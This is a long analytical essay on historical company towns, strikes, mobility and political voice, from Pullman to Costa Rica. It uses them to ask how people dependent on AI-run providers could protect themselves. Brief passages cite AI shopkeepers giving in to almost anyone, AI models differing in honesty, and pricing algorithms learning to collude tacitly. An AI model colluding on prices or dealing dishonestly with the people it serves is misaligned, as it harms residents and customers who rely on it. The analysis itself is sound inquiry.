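The financial panic of 1893 nearly ended orders for railway cars. The company had employed 5,816 people at Pullman, and by November only about 2,000 were left. It then cut wages so that it could bid for work at or below cost, and by April 1894 it had about 4,200 people on its payroll. The United States Strike Commission's *The Pullman Strike* puts the average wage cut at about 25%. The company's figure was 19% for all shop workers and nearly 23% for skilled mechanics, whose average pay fell from $2.63 to $2.03 a day. The company did not cut the salaries of managers or officers.

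Many people lost more than these figures suggest, because the company shared out the available work instead of dismissing everyone it couldn't keep busy. Coombs, a car builder, had his hourly pay cut from 25 cents to 21½ cents, and he worked barely half time, so he made $346 in a year.

In the year to July 1893, the Pullman company paid $7.22 million in wages and $2.52 million in dividends. The following year, wages fell to $4.47 million while dividends rose to $2.88 million. Critics have quoted these totals ever since, but the 38% fall in total wages was far larger than the fall in wage rates because it also reflects lost jobs and the strike. The company closed its Detroit works in August 1893, and the 800 or so people who had worked there would have earned about $490,000 a year at the average Pullman wage. The strike removed roughly another $350,000. Together these account for about 30%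 of the fall. The dividend was 8% of the company's $36 million capital, its usual rate, so the total probably rose because the company had issued new shares. Shareholders still received their usual return in a year when wage rates fell.

The rents stayed the same. The commission found them 20% to 25% higher than rents nearby for similar housing, leaving aside the parks, paving and drains. It wrote that these amenities "have little money value to employees, especially when they lack bread". The company replied that the cheaper houses nearby were mostly wooden, on unpaved streets without sewers, and that its own houses had earned under 4% in the past two years. It also pointed out that it had never raised rents when wages went up. Both sides may have been right. The town's amenities made it expensive, and residents whose pay had fallen could not give them up for a lower rent without moving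 out.

A local minister, William Carwardine, wrote about a skilled man who worked ten hours a day for twelve days and earned $9.07, of which $9 went to rent. The company checked its records and objected that the man had worked less than 44 hours, but it did not dispute that he had only seven cents left after rent.

About two-thirds of the shop employees lived in the town of Pullman. Pullman and Wickes stress that only a third were tenants, but another third lodged there. No rule required employees to live in the town, but the commission thought that many stayed for fear of losing work, since everyone assumed the company would favour its tenants when work was scarce.

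In March 1894 Pullman workers began to join the American Railway Union, which Eugene Debs had founded the year before. In May a committee of more than forty met Wickes and asked him to restore the wages of early 1893. The company promised to investigate complaints about foremen and offered to open its books, but refused to change wages or rents. The next day it laid off three of the committee's members. Wickes maintained that the foremen hadn't known the three were on the committee, but nobody explained this to the workers at the time. That night the local union branches voted to strike, against the advice of the union's national officers.

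The company's own figures give a rough idea of what it would have cost to give way.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Dividends, year to July 1894 | $2,880,000 |
| Restoring the old wages for a year (estimate) | $525,000 |
| Net loss on car contracts, August 1893 to April 1894 | $52,000 |
| Cutting all house rents by a fifth for a year (estimate) | $29,000 |

The wage estimate is a quarter of the $7,000 daily payroll, the company's figure for the cost of the demand, multiplied by 300 working days. The rent estimate is 1,200 homes multiplied by the average rent of $10 a month.

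The company had a reasonable case on wages. The price of railway cars had fallen by an average of 24%, and even after the pay cut, rivals underbid the company on nearly half the work it sought. At the old rates it would have won fewer orders and employed fewer people. Its case on rents was much weaker. Cutting rents by a fifth would have cost about 1% of the dividend, and the commission thought that a slight concession would probably have averted the strike if the company had also been more careful about the committee's members.

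The company refused arbitration, though the union, a committee of the workers, the Civic Federation of Chicago, and the mayors of Chicago and Detroit all asked for it. George Pullman answered that the shops were losing money and that no third party's opinion could change that fact. His answer did not address the rents, which the company chose. The company said that wages and rents were separate matters, and that no other landlord had to let arbitrators set rents. It did account for the two separately, but its tenants paid their rent out of their wages.

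### Why stopping work cost the company so little

About 2,500 people walked out on May 11, and the company sent the remaining 600 home. The shops stayed shut until August.

In May 1894 the company hardly needed its car builders, because it had about 400 sleeping cars in storage and no use for more. Its main income came from cars already running, and the National Park Service's *The Strike of 1894* notes that it could get through a stoppage on its existing leases. By its own account it was losing money on most of the cars it was building for others, so the strike saved it some money. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, the provider's outside option had improved so much that little was left to bargain over.

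The Strike Commission thought the company had kept the shops open mainly to stop its plant from rusting, keep competitors out, have skilled people ready for a recovery and go on collecting rent, rather than for the workers' sake. The workers therefore had some value to the company even in a slump, but it could manage without them for a few months, which was longer than they could manage without pay.

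The same union had won a strike that spring against the Great Northern Railroad, which had cut wages three times within a year. Its workers stopped the trains for 18 days, and the company granted nearly everything they asked. Debs led both disputes during the same depression, but a strike cuts off a railway's income immediately, which it doesn't do to a manufacturer whose railway cars aren't selling.

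Housing was not the main reason for the strikers' defeat at Pullman. The company had built no model town for its repair shop in St Louis, where 291 of the 371 workers struck in June. High unemployment was enough to let it find all the replacements it needed there in about two weeks, and it took back only about 60 of the strikers.

### The boycott and the troops

The company needed its sleeping cars to keep moving, and the people who could stop them worked for other firms. On June 26 the union's members began refusing to handle trains with Pullman cars. Debs had predicted that the switchmen, who put trains together, would refuse to handle the cars, the railways would dismiss them, and other railwaymen would walk out in support. According to Hannon, about 125,000 workers on 29 railways had stopped work within four days.

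The boycott could have been stronger if the union had admitted the company's porters, who were nearly all Black and worked inside the boycotted cars. The United States Strike Commission's *The American Railway Union* records that the union admitted only people "born of white parents".

The railways' own organisation, the General Managers' Association, represented 24 lines that met in Chicago. It recruited some 2,500 strikebreakers, mostly from eastern cities. It also had Pullman cars attached to mail trains, so that anyone who refused to move the cars would hold up the post, which gave the federal government a reason to intervene. The attorney general, Richard Olney, was still receiving more than $10,000 a year from a railway, on top of his government salary of $8,000. He hired the managers' lawyer to help run the case.

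On July 2, two federal judges ordered the union's leaders not even to persuade railway workers to stop work. More than 14,000 soldiers, militiamen, deputies and police were eventually on duty in Chicago. The Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890* lists the commission's figures, which include 12 people fatally shot and 515 arrests. Debs went to prison for six months for defying the court, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 1895.

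Most of the financial losses fell on people who had no part in the original dispute. Pullman's workers lost about $350,000 in wages, but railway workers lost about four times as much and the railways lost over $5 million. The boycott put more pressure on the railways than on the company, and the railways responded by trying to break the union. The commission thought the union had been wrong to admit car builders at all, because this drew it into a fight for people outside its trade. That may have been sound advice for a railway union, but without the railwaymen the Pullman strikers had nobody who could cut off the company's income.

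The commission's conclusions, printed in Teaching American History's *Report on the Chicago Strike*, largely favoured unions. The commission argued that the 24 railways had stopped competing for switchmen and had in effect become one employer, so workers needed to combine too. It urged companies to recognise unions and settle disputes by conciliation and arbitration.

### Hunger after the strike

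When the shops reopened in August, the company made applicants leave the union. By August 24 it had 2,337 people at work, 559 of them new. Tenants did not get the preference people had expected. Of the 563 workers who had owned homes before the strike, 461 were back, while the number of tenants on the payroll fell from 1,026 to 466. The comparison is rough because some tenants may have moved away and been rehired, but renting from the company had not protected many jobs.

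On August 17 a committee signing itself "The Starving Citizens of Pullman" wrote to the governor of Illinois, John Altgeld, that more than 1,600 families were destitute and had no money to leave. Altgeld visited their kitchens and bedrooms and, in *Letters*, told George Pullman that the relief committee had just given each family two pounds of oatmeal and two of cornmeal, and had nothing left. A strike in a town with one employer stops most of the town's income at once. Altgeld wrote that poor people elsewhere usually had neighbours who could help, but in Pullman even those who had gone back to work had nothing to spare.

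Altgeld suggested that the company cancel all rent until October and share out the work. George Pullman answered that the strikers had refused more than $300,000 in wages, and that the company had tried part-time work the previous winter, which had only made wages look worse than they were. Pullman did not cancel any rent, and Altgeld then appealed to the public for food.

Yet the company evicted nobody. By the end of the strike its tenants owed about $70,000, equal to nearly six months' rent on every home, and the commission put this down to leniency. The company may also have seen little point in emptying houses that it couldn't fill. Either way, the residents kept their homes through a strike that they lost. (A court later ordered the company to sell the town.)

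### Evictions in the coalfields

Coal companies were much more willing to evict. A mine in a remote valley needed its houses for working miners, and a striking family occupied a house that a replacement's family could have used. West Virginia courts treated a miner's house as part of the job rather than as an ordinary tenancy, so a miner who stopped work lost the right to stay, often within days.

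Strikers therefore needed housing as well as food. The United Mine Workers, the main miners' union, rented land outside the companies' property, put up tents and paid a weekly allowance from the dues of miners still working elsewhere. In May 1920 private detectives evicted union families at Matewan, West Virginia. The gunfight that followed killed seven detectives, two miners and the town's mayor.

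The largest of these conflicts began in southern Colorado in September 1913, when more than 10,000 miners struck. The biggest employer was the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, which the Rockefeller family controlled. The miners wanted the company to recognise their union and the state to enforce its own mining laws. They also wanted the right to choose their own housing, shops and doctors, so total provision was one of their complaints. Families left the company houses, and about 1,200 people spent the winter in tents at Ludlow.

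The governor sent the state militia. By April 1914 Colorado could no longer afford most of it, and many of the men who remained were mine guards and other company employees. On April 20 they fought the strikers for most of the day and burned the tents. Who fired first is still disputed. All accounts agree that two women and eleven children died in a pit beneath one tent, where they had gone to escape the gunfire. Estimates of the total killed that day range from about 19 to 26. Armed miners then attacked mines across the district until President Wilson sent federal troops. Estimates of the deaths over the whole conflict range from 69 to 199.

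The strike ended in December 1914, when the union ran out of money. The company did not recognise the union until 1933, after federal law had begun to protect the right to organise. Public anger at the Rockefellers brought some improvements sooner, including a system of elected workers' representatives that the company designed and controlled.

Eviction did not always weaken a strike. It brought the miners together in a camp that the union ran, where the employer could no longer threaten to take their homes. But they could hold out for fifteen months only because the union had in effect become a second provider, with land, tents and money.

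### A strike against a generous employer

Milton Hershey is a better match for a benevolent provider than George Pullman, who expected a return on everything he built, or the coal companies, which hardly pretended to be kind. From 1903 Hershey built a chocolate factory and a town in the Pennsylvania countryside, with a park, schools and good houses that workers could buy. During the Depression he employed several hundred people to build a hotel, a community centre and a sports arena. He gave most of his fortune to a trust for a school for orphans.

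On April 2, 1937, several hundred of his workers sat down inside the factory and refused to leave. Their union accused the company of ignoring seniority when it decided whom to lay off. A sit-down strike keeps out replacement workers because the strikers occupy the workplace. The strike also stopped the factory from taking milk, and local dairy farmers had nowhere else to sell so much of it. On April 7 a crowd of farmers and non-striking workers broke in with clubs and beat the strikers out of the building, but nobody died.

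Five days later the Supreme Court upheld the National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 law that requires employers to bargain with a union if most of their workers choose one. By 1939 Hershey's workers had a union contract, though not through the union that had led the sit-down.

The dispute suggests that people can be well provided for and still want terms that their provider can't change at will. Hershey had given his workers a great deal, and the strikers wanted a rule about who would lose their job first. But a large part of the town took his side, some out of gratitude and some because the strike was ruining them. A kind AI-run provider could have at least as many defenders. If a protest held up the week's food, the protesters' neighbours might be the first to try to stop it.

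### What is left when AI does the work

These famous disputes probably make strikes in company towns look more hopeless than they were, because violent failures become famous more easily than quiet settlements. They are still a fair guide to what strikers needed. Strikers had to withhold something the employer could not replace and live in the meantime on support the employer did not control. Where those ran out, they needed a government that would at least stay neutral.

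An enterprise whose AI systems did all the work would take away the first of these. It would also take away a weaker protection that Pullman's workers had before they struck, which was the company's interest in keeping them. Wickes told the commission that the company had taken orders at a loss partly to "keep our force together" until business recovered. Skilled workers who leave in a slump are hard to get back. AI systems can be switched off in a slump and switched on again afterward, so an enterprise that relied on them would not have this reason to keep providing for people.

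Striking miners in one state could live in tents because miners in other states were earning wages and paying union dues. If AI had replaced most workers everywhere, there would be few dues to collect, so a strike fund would have to come from savings, charity or a rival provider. The tents would also need to stand on land the company didn't own.

The kind of help that railwaymen gave the Pullman strikers might survive longest. The switchmen mattered because they were few and trains could not run without them. An AI-run provider might need a few hundred human electricians long after it had stopped needing anybody else. Those electricians could stop the whole enterprise on behalf of people who had no work to withhold. But they would have to be willing, and the provider would have good reason to treat them especially well. They might also be breaking US law, which has barred most unions from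 this kind of boycott since 1947.

The analogy with Pullman also fails in a way that favours the recipients. George Pullman would not give in, whereas the AI shopkeepers in Anthropic's trials gave in to almost anyone who asked. A protest might persuade a provider like that even if it cost the provider nothing. But the weakness is expensive, and the owners could fix it in the next model, as Anthropic partly did.

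### Refusing rent, boycotting and disrupting

Tenants can stop paying rent even if nobody needs their labour. Pullman's tenants did so without quite intending to, and they came to owe $70,000, more than the company's net loss on its car contracts. But the company had a surplus of about $25 million, and the unpaid rent did not change its position.

Rent refusal worked better in Glasgow in 1915, when landlords raised rents in a city full of wartime shipyards and munitions works. About 20,000 households refused to pay the increases. When a landlord took some of them to court in November, thousands of shipyard workers left their jobs and marched there. The landlord's case collapsed, and before the end of the year Parliament had frozen rents at their pre-war level. The tenants deserve much of the credit, but the government also feared losing ships and shells. It is hard to say how the tenants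 would have fared if nobody had needed the shipyard workers. Residents also could not withhold rent from a provider that housed them for free.

A boycott can work even if no one has labour to withhold, provided that the company has customers elsewhere who are free to leave. An AI company that housed one town and sold its services to millions of other people might care a great deal about its reputation. The town's residents could do little more than tell those customers their story, since they would depend on the company for food and could not join the boycott. A boycott could not put pressure on a company that sold nothing outside the town.

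People who neither work for the company nor buy from it can still disrupt it, for example by blocking a gate. During the Pullman strike of 1894, disruption gave the authorities an excuse to intervene. The railways attached Pullman cars to mail trains, so workers who refused to move the cars were also obstructing the mail. Under total provision, the authorities would not need such an excuse, because most of the town would want the gate cleared.

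To show that any of these could replace a strike, recipients would have to use it to win something that the provider had firmly refused and could keep refusing without much harm to itself, such as lower rents at Pullman. They would have to win it without help from workers the provider still needed, or the Glasgow explanation would apply again. The concession should outlast the protest, and the organisers should keep their homes. It would be a better test if the provider had already refused for several months, since one that gave way at the first complaint might have agreed to a polite request.

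## Whether being able to leave protects residents

A strike needs organisation, money and allies, but a miner who disliked one company town could move to another. If enough miners left, a bad employer would have to improve its terms even without a strike. Price Fishback, the economic historian whom Tabarrok cited on store prices, argues that this largely happened in the American coalfields and protected miners whether or not their employer was kind.

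### How a rival mine could hold down the price of flour

Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?*, accepts that coal companies may have tried to exploit a local monopoly. But he argues, as Tabarrok did in defending company towns, that a mine with an expensive store had to pay higher wages to keep its miners, so it gained little by overcharging.

Food took about 45% of a miner's budget in southern West Virginia, so a mine whose store charged 4% more for food would have had to raise pay by only about 2% to stay as attractive to miners. Fishback's argument is therefore consistent with expensive stores, provided that wages made up the difference, and store prices alone can't prove it right or wrong.

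Mines sometimes competed for workers on store prices. In 1916, when miners were in demand, a non-union operator named Jairus Collins attracted workers by cutting his store's prices "to the bone". A store that charges everyone the same has to cut its prices for everyone, so some miners' readiness to leave also protected customers who had no intention of moving.

Being able to leave protects miners only when other mines have jobs to offer. Fishback found that conditions varied with the state of the labour market. He also notes that miners knew less about store prices at other mines than about wages there, so in a slump a company could raise its store prices before it cut pay.

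### Prices, debt and scrip

The best price figures come from the United States Coal Commission, a federal inquiry that surveyed mining districts in 1922. Boyd reports these gaps:

| Stores | Compared with | Difference in price |
|---|---|---|
| New River district, West Virginia | City of Charleston | about 9% higher |
| Kanawha district, West Virginia | City of Charleston | about 5% higher |
| Company stores, southern West Virginia | Independent stores there | 4.2% higher |
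| Company stores, Alabama | Independent stores there | 7% higher |

In other districts prices were no higher than in the nearest city. Rail freight from Charleston explained about half of the New River price gap for flour and 22% of it for oats. Fishback regards 4.2% as the largest premium a company store could charge for being close by, and thinks higher wages offset part of that premium.

The stores did make money. At the Stonega mines in Virginia, which Fishback considers fairly typical, store profits were between 10% and 15% of sales from 1910 to 1915 and averaged about 6% from 1916 to 1929. In the 1910 census of mines, many companies reported that they lost money on coal and survived on sales to their own employees. Critics have taken this as proof of exploitation, but the same accounts could also fit Fishback's argument, because a mine that paid high wages to make up for high store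 prices would show a loss on coal and a profit at the store.

Fishback found that scrip, the company store's private currency, was mostly an advance between paydays, and that miners received the rest of their wages in cash. Companies seldom let a debt run for more than two weeks, and most miners drew no more than 60% of their pay in scrip. The National Park Service's *Scrip* describes the same system at the Stearns Company in Kentucky, where the average miner had some pay left after deductions for rent, tools and scrip. The average doesn't show the families who had nothing left, and there must have been more of them in 1933, when annual wages at Stearns had fallen to $235 per person from $852 ten years earlier.

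A miner who needed cash before payday could sell scrip, but at a loss. In West Virginia in 1908, saloons and independent shopkeepers bought it for 65% to 85% of its face value, and most companies banned the trade. Fishback warns against using the discount to measure how much the company store overcharged, because miners often sold scrip to pay for things the company didn't offer. But the discount does show how much miners would give up for money they could spend elsewhere.

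### How far mine owners could push wages down

Economists call a labour market with a single buyer a monopsony, and they measure the buyer's power by how many workers leave when it cuts pay. Boal and Ransom, in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, give the standard result. An employer that wants the most profit will choose a wage such that

(value of the last worker's output − wage) / wage = 1/*e*

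where *e* is the percentage of the workforce that it would lose by cutting wages by 1%. If it would lose 5%, the last worker produces 20% more than the wage. If it would lose everybody, the gap is zero.

Boal (1995), in *Testing for Employer Monopsony in Turn-of-the-Century Coal Mining*, estimated these responses from county records of non-union mining in West Virginia between 1897 and 1932. A company that cut wages by 1% lost at least 2% of its workers within the year and most of them in the long run. An owner who cared only about the current year could have kept the gap as high as 50%. After including the later departures, Boal found that owners who discounted the future by no more than 10% a year would have pushed wages down by only about 5%.

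Miners moved a lot. Fishback's later survey of the period, quoted in Bet On It's *Unfettered*, puts the separation rate in coal mining at about 115% in 1921, much the same as in small and medium-sized factories. At that rate, a mine with 100 workers would have had about 115 departures in a year. But the figure counts workers who lost their jobs as well as those who quit, so it can't show how many left for something better.

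Boal's estimates are good evidence that a single mine, or even a single county, had little power over wages, but weaker evidence about the whole coalfield, because comparing counties would tend to miss low pay that they all shared. Boyd suspects that low pay across the coalfield was the real problem. He built a food price index from the commission's data and found prices up to 15% lower in districts such as Illinois and Ohio, where few miners lived in company towns. Real incomes were about 70% higher in a district like Illinois. Boyd concludes that miners moved easily within a district but not between districts.

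Fishback replies that many people moved in and out of coal mining altogether. Illinois miners also had a strong union, which might explain their higher incomes without company towns playing a part. Illinois employers had not always faced much competition for workers. Rubens (2024), in *Labor Market Power and Factor-Biased Technology Adoption*, finds that these employers' power over the labour market grew during the 1890s, and estimates that without this growth they would have used 23% fewer mechanical coal cutters. An owner is more willing to buy a machine if the workers can't later demand a share of what it earns. So when workers find it hard to leave, their employer may have more reason to mechanise.

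A 5% effect on wages also doesn't measure a company's power to evict. A company could pay the going rate and still be able to evict a family.

### The United Fruit Company in Costa Rica

The strongest evidence that the ability to leave can improve provision comes from banana plantations in Costa Rica. The United Fruit Company, an American firm, held a concession of nearly 9% of the country's land from 1899 to 1984. It was the only employer in the concession and required its workers to live on the plantations, where it supplied houses, schools, hospitals and shops. *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022) found that this arrangement left people better off for decades, and that the company invested more where its workers were more mobile.

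The company chose good banana country, so comparing its land with other land would be misleading. A better comparison is possible along a stretch of the boundary that the government redrew in 1904 to settle a dispute. The new line followed a river only roughly, because the government didn't want to split existing plots, and the law prohibited selling the excluded land back to the company. Almost nobody had lived in the area before. The land just inside this stretch was much like the land just outside it in height, slope and temperature, so it is reasonable to attribute a sudden difference at the line to the company.

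An earlier version of the study, *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2020), compares 8,786 households within five kilometres of the line in four censuses between 1973 and 2011. A household counts as poor if it falls short in housing, sanitation, education or capacity to consume. About 48% of all the households were poor, and those on former company land were 12.4 percentage points less likely to be poor. The gap was widest in 1973, and just over half of it had closed by 2011, a generation after the company left.

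In the *Supplement to “Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development”* (2022), Méndez and Van Patten repeated the analysis with false boundaries two and four kilometres from the real one. The effect disappeared, as it should if the company caused it. In 1973, migrants to the company's land had about four months less schooling than migrants to the land outside, so the company had not attracted unusually well-educated people.

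The company's spending is the likely cause. Between 1947 and 1963, its schools spent an average of 23% more per pupil than the government's. Its reports show that it provided such services to keep workers from leaving. In the early 1920s, labourers in one division stayed for less than two months on average, often leaving because coffee growers paid well at harvest time. The 1925 report recommended better camps, gardens, schools and entertainment for families because the company had to "take an interest in our people" to keep them.

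Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten tested this explanation by asking whether company districts closer to good coffee land were better off later. Where the outside option in 1973 was one percentage point higher on their coffee-based measure, households were 2.8 percentage points less likely to be poor in 2000 and 2011. They had no spending figures for individual districts, so they inferred the role of company spending from the link between coffee land and later poverty. Districts near coffee land might have prospered for other reasons, and they call the calculation "heroic". The company's explanation of its spending makes the inference more believable.

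They also built a model of the economy to estimate what would have happened under other conditions. With workers as mobile as they really were, the company raised national welfare by 2.9%. With workers half as mobile, it would have lowered it by 6%. The model also gives the effect of the company on its own region, both as the only employer and in a competitive labour market:

| Change in the company's region | Only employer | Competitive labour market |
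|---|---|---|
| Wages | −7.8% | +14.9% |
| Schools, hospitals and other amenities | +38.1% | +11.2% |
| Overall welfare | +22.9% | +19.1% |

People do slightly better under the single employer, which supports the view that good provision is what matters. The result assumes that schools and hospitals make workers more productive. It also depends on the alternative being poor. The government could collect only 13% of national income in tax, and if it had been able to collect 19%, the company would have lowered national welfare. The single employer also pays workers in a form that is hard to take with them when they leave. They can save wages to pay for a move, but they lose access to the company's hospital, although a child who has learned to read keeps that skill.

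In Colombia, where the same company operated, armed forces stopped workers from forming unions or leaving the plantations around Santa Marta and Ciénaga, which are now among the country's poorest cities. Costa Rica had stronger democratic institutions, and many of its elite grew coffee and wanted labourers to be free to come and pick it. So workers in Costa Rica were free to leave partly because other powerful people needed their labour.

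### What kept people from leaving

Debt probably kept fewer coal miners from leaving than mining songs suggest, since most owed no more than two weeks' groceries. Scrip was a more widespread problem. At Stonega, customers paid for between 85% and 97% of store purchases with coupons or on account, and a family that had already spent most of its wages this way had little cash on payday for train fares.

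When employers were short of workers, distance mattered less because they would pay the fare. Between 1910 and 1923, 16% to 37% of the men Stonega brought in at its own expense left without doing any work, often for another mine. Leaving the industry may have been harder than changing mines. *Life Ain't Fair for a Miner's Son* (Carlston, 2023) finds that although miners earned good wages, their sons usually did worse than the sons of manufacturing workers.

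The home was a bigger obstacle because it came with the job. Leases generally let the company end a tenancy at about five days' notice, and many barred anyone who wasn't an employee from living in the house. A single man could manage that, but a family with small children needed somewhere to go within the week. Renting probably made it easier to leave, as Tabarrok argued, for people who planned their departure, but five days was very little time for someone who lost a job without warning or wanted to quit after a quarrel with a foreman.

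Some workers, including many at Pullman, rented company housing in the hope of protecting their jobs. Some West Virginia miners complained that if they shopped outside the company store, the company began finding fault with their coal.

### When no one is hiring

Fishback's mechanism depends on employers needing workers. Jairus Collins cut prices to attract miners, and United Fruit built schools to keep labourers. A provider whose AI systems and robots do all the work has no workers to attract or keep, so it lacks these reasons to cut prices or build schools.

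Finding a new place to live would be just as hard as leaving. A miner who left one town was useful to the next and might get a free train ticket, but for another AI-run provider the same person would be one more to support. It might admit them out of kindness, but a provider that took everyone could fill up with people leaving worse ones, and would then have a reason to stop admitting them. There would also be no coffee growers to insist that people stay free to move.

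Competition for customers could replace competition for workers if residents had money to spend and a rival provider to spend it with. The money could come from savings, from shares in the AI companies or from the state. Suppose the state pays $100 a week for each resident to whichever provider that resident chooses, and good provision costs $80, leaving the provider $20 per resident. If the provider cuts its spending to $70, it makes $30 on each resident who stays, so the cut raises its total profit as long as fewer than a third of residents leave.

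If residents moved as readily as West Virginia's miners, the enterprise would have some reason to hesitate before cutting what it provides. If 2% left for every 1% cut, it would lose about a quarter of its residents in the first year. The cut would be profitable at first, then unprofitable as more people left. But a family that had to replace its home, food and doctor all at once would presumably move less readily than a miner changing mines.

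An AI-run provider could also weaken the protection that mobile people used to give their neighbours. The coal company's store had one price for flour, so any price cut made to keep miners who might leave also helped those who couldn't. A provider that knew each resident well could find out who was about to leave and offer only that person a better flat. The young and healthy, who can move most easily, might then get excellent terms while an old couple in the same building got worse ones. A rule that everybody must get the same terms would prevent this, if someone outside the enterprise could check that it was followed.

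### Two providers with the same AI

A second provider gives people a real choice only if it can be good when the first one is bad. Two enterprises might have different owners but run on the same AI model. If an update made the model worse at ordering food, both would run short at the same time, and residents would have nowhere better to go when they most wanted to leave.

The developer could also raise the fee it charges both enterprises. Each would pass some of the increase on to residents, and neither would lose customers to the other. The developer would be paid whichever one people chose. Residents would be a little like miners in a valley where one company owns both mines, so that moving between them would not raise their wages.

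Sharing a model might even make the two providers agree about individuals. Suppose one refuses to house a man because its AI predicts from his complaints that he will be troublesome. If he applies to the other, the same model is given much the same history and may well reach the same conclusion, even if the companies never discuss him. In a coalfield, he might have found a foreman who didn't care about the complaints.

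Leaving would protect residents more if providers used different models. The models in Andon Labs' trial of fifteen small businesses differed in honesty, so residents who changed providers could be treated differently. Having different models wouldn't guarantee competition on price, though. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing algorithms in a simulated market can learn to keep prices high without communicating or being told to. That market was far simpler than a town, but a provider's AI would also be far more capable than those algorithms.

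A shared model is less of a problem if each provider can run its own copy, because the developer could not then raise the fee or force an update on both. The copies would still have the same blind spots, and either provider might depend on the other's warehouses, power station or land.

### Forgetting how to live without a provider

People with no rival provider could still leave if they could supply themselves. Coal towns appeared mostly where there was little farming, so a miner without a job could seldom fall back on a local farm. A population under total provision might begin with plenty of farmers, cooks, plumbers and nurses and gradually lose them.

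If a town's plumbers were of all working ages and nobody trained after the provider arrived, half of them would have retired within about twenty years and all of them within forty. The remaining plumbers would be out of practice long before they retired. In the earlier bargaining example, the recipients' outside option might fall from 60 to 20 without the provider doing anything to lower it. The recipients could easily fail to notice, because the plumbing would be working perfectly.

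Skills are easier to recover than this suggests. Books and videos would survive, and an AI could patiently teach a beginner to mend a pipe. But learning would take time, and people who had just lost their food supply would have very little. They would also need land, seed, tools and spare parts. After two years, a town that had forgotten how to farm but kept its farmland would probably be better off than one that remembered how but had built flats on every field.

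Keeping some ability to self-supply need not cost much. A few working farms, and a few people in each trade who practised regularly and trained others, would shorten the dangerous period. A benevolent provider could pay for this at little risk to itself if recipients are like the wives whose own incomes made them more likely to leave only when their marriages were unhappy. But the farms would look wasteful in every year when nothing went wrong, and a well-meaning AI manager told to get the most welfare from its budget might close them.

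### Drawing the boundary again

The Costa Rican study's design could be adapted to test whether being able to leave protects people whose work nobody needs. The same AI-run provider would have to serve both sides of a boundary drawn for unrelated reasons. Residents on one side could transfer a weekly payment to a rival that used a different model and owned its own supplies, while those on the other could move away, but the provider would lose no money when they did.

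If food, repairs and medical care stayed equally good whether or not payments could follow residents who left, the provider's goodwill would be a likelier explanation than the threat of losing customers. The comparison would need to include at least one bad year, when costs rose and the provider wanted to cut something. If it cut less where payments could follow residents, competition for customers would be protecting them, as competition for miners did in Fishback's coal towns. If the provider spared only the residents who had threatened to leave, being able to leave would be protecting only those residents.

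Old company records could help answer the historical half of the question. When a mine closed, miners at the next one had fewer places to go. If the remaining mine then raised its store prices or cut wages by more than the state of the coal trade could explain, the chance to move to the closed one had been protecting them. If nothing changed, something other than the chance to leave explains the prices they paid for flour.

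## Whether dependent people keep a political voice

Recipients who can neither strike nor leave might still vote, complain and organise. Goldstein and Salib, who doubt that AI would leave most people powerless, base much of their argument on the vote. But a vote protects people only if they can use it against the provider, and dependence could hinder this in three ways. People might keep quiet because they fear losing their supply. They might back the provider out of gratitude or contentment. Or they might want to oppose it but have nowhere to meet, because it owns every hall and pavement.

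### Who owns the pavement

In the 1940s the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned all of Chickasaw, Alabama, a suburb of Mobile, including the houses, streets, sewers and shops. It also paid the deputy sheriff who policed the town. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, stood on the pavement near the post office and offered people religious literature. The company told her she needed a permit and that it wouldn't give her one. She refused to leave, the deputy arrested her, and a state court convicted her of trespass.

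In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to three. Justice Hugo Black relied on the settled rule that no American town may ban religious or political literature from its streets. The people of Chickasaw couldn't have passed such a ban even if together they had owned all the town's homes, shops and pavements, and Black saw no reason why a single owner should be able to. Alabama compared the company to a householder setting rules for guests. Black answered that the more owners open their property to the public for their own advantage, the more the public's rights limit their control over it, as was already the case for owners of toll bridges and ferries.

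He also argued that residents of company towns take part in decisions about their community and country, so they need uncensored information as much as anyone else does. Many people lived in such towns. In the early 1920s about half of America's soft-coal miners lived in company houses, and in West Virginia almost 80% did. Justice Stanley Reed, dissenting, objected that the ruling let people stay on private land against the owner's wishes merely because they wanted to spread their religion there.

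The decision left the company with considerable power. The court accepted that Alabama law allowed the company to close its streets to the public, and much of Black's reasoning relied on their being open. The ruling might therefore not cover a provider that gated its town. Marsh also faced a criminal charge rather than eviction, so the court did not have to decide whether the company could refuse to renew the lease of a tenant who handed out the same leaflets.

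In 1968 the court extended the principle to a Pennsylvania shopping centre where union members were picketing a supermarket. Black himself dissented because he thought *Marsh* covered only property with all the features of a town, and the court soon adopted his narrower view. In *Lloyd v. Tanner* (1972) it let a shopping centre in Portland, Oregon, stop people handing out leaflets against the Vietnam War, and in *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976) it held that the Constitution gave strikers no right to picket inside a mall. States may protect speech in such places under their own constitutions, as California does.

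Total provision might pass even the narrowed test, since one enterprise would own something very like a town. But a right to speak on the enterprise's streets doesn't include a right to its supplies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private electricity company in Pennsylvania had cut off a customer. The court held that the company didn't owe her the notice and hearing that the Constitution requires of a government, even though the state regulated it heavily and it had something close to a monopoly. An ordinary law could impose that duty. Without one, an American provider might have to let a critic speak in the street but still be free to stop supplying her.

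### Threats and the secret ballot

Until 1958, Chilean voters had to ask for the ballot paper of the party they supported, so anyone watching could tell how they voted. On the large estates, permanent workers called inquilinos lived on their landlord's land. Only literate people could register to vote, so landlords taught these workers to sign their names and then went to the polls with them (Baland and Robinson 2006, *Land and Power*). Landlords also questioned visitors to workers' homes, and the law banned farm unions.

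Landlords could control votes because inquilinos lived relatively well and, if expelled, would join a much poorer class of migrant labourers. In Baland and Robinson's model, landlords can't watch every worker all day, so they pay somewhat more than workers could get elsewhere, which makes dismissal a real loss. The threat of dismissal makes people work hard, and landlords can also use it to control their votes for less than a party would pay to buy them one by one.

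The more a benevolent provider gives people, the more they have to lose by offending it, unless its generosity also improves what they could get elsewhere.

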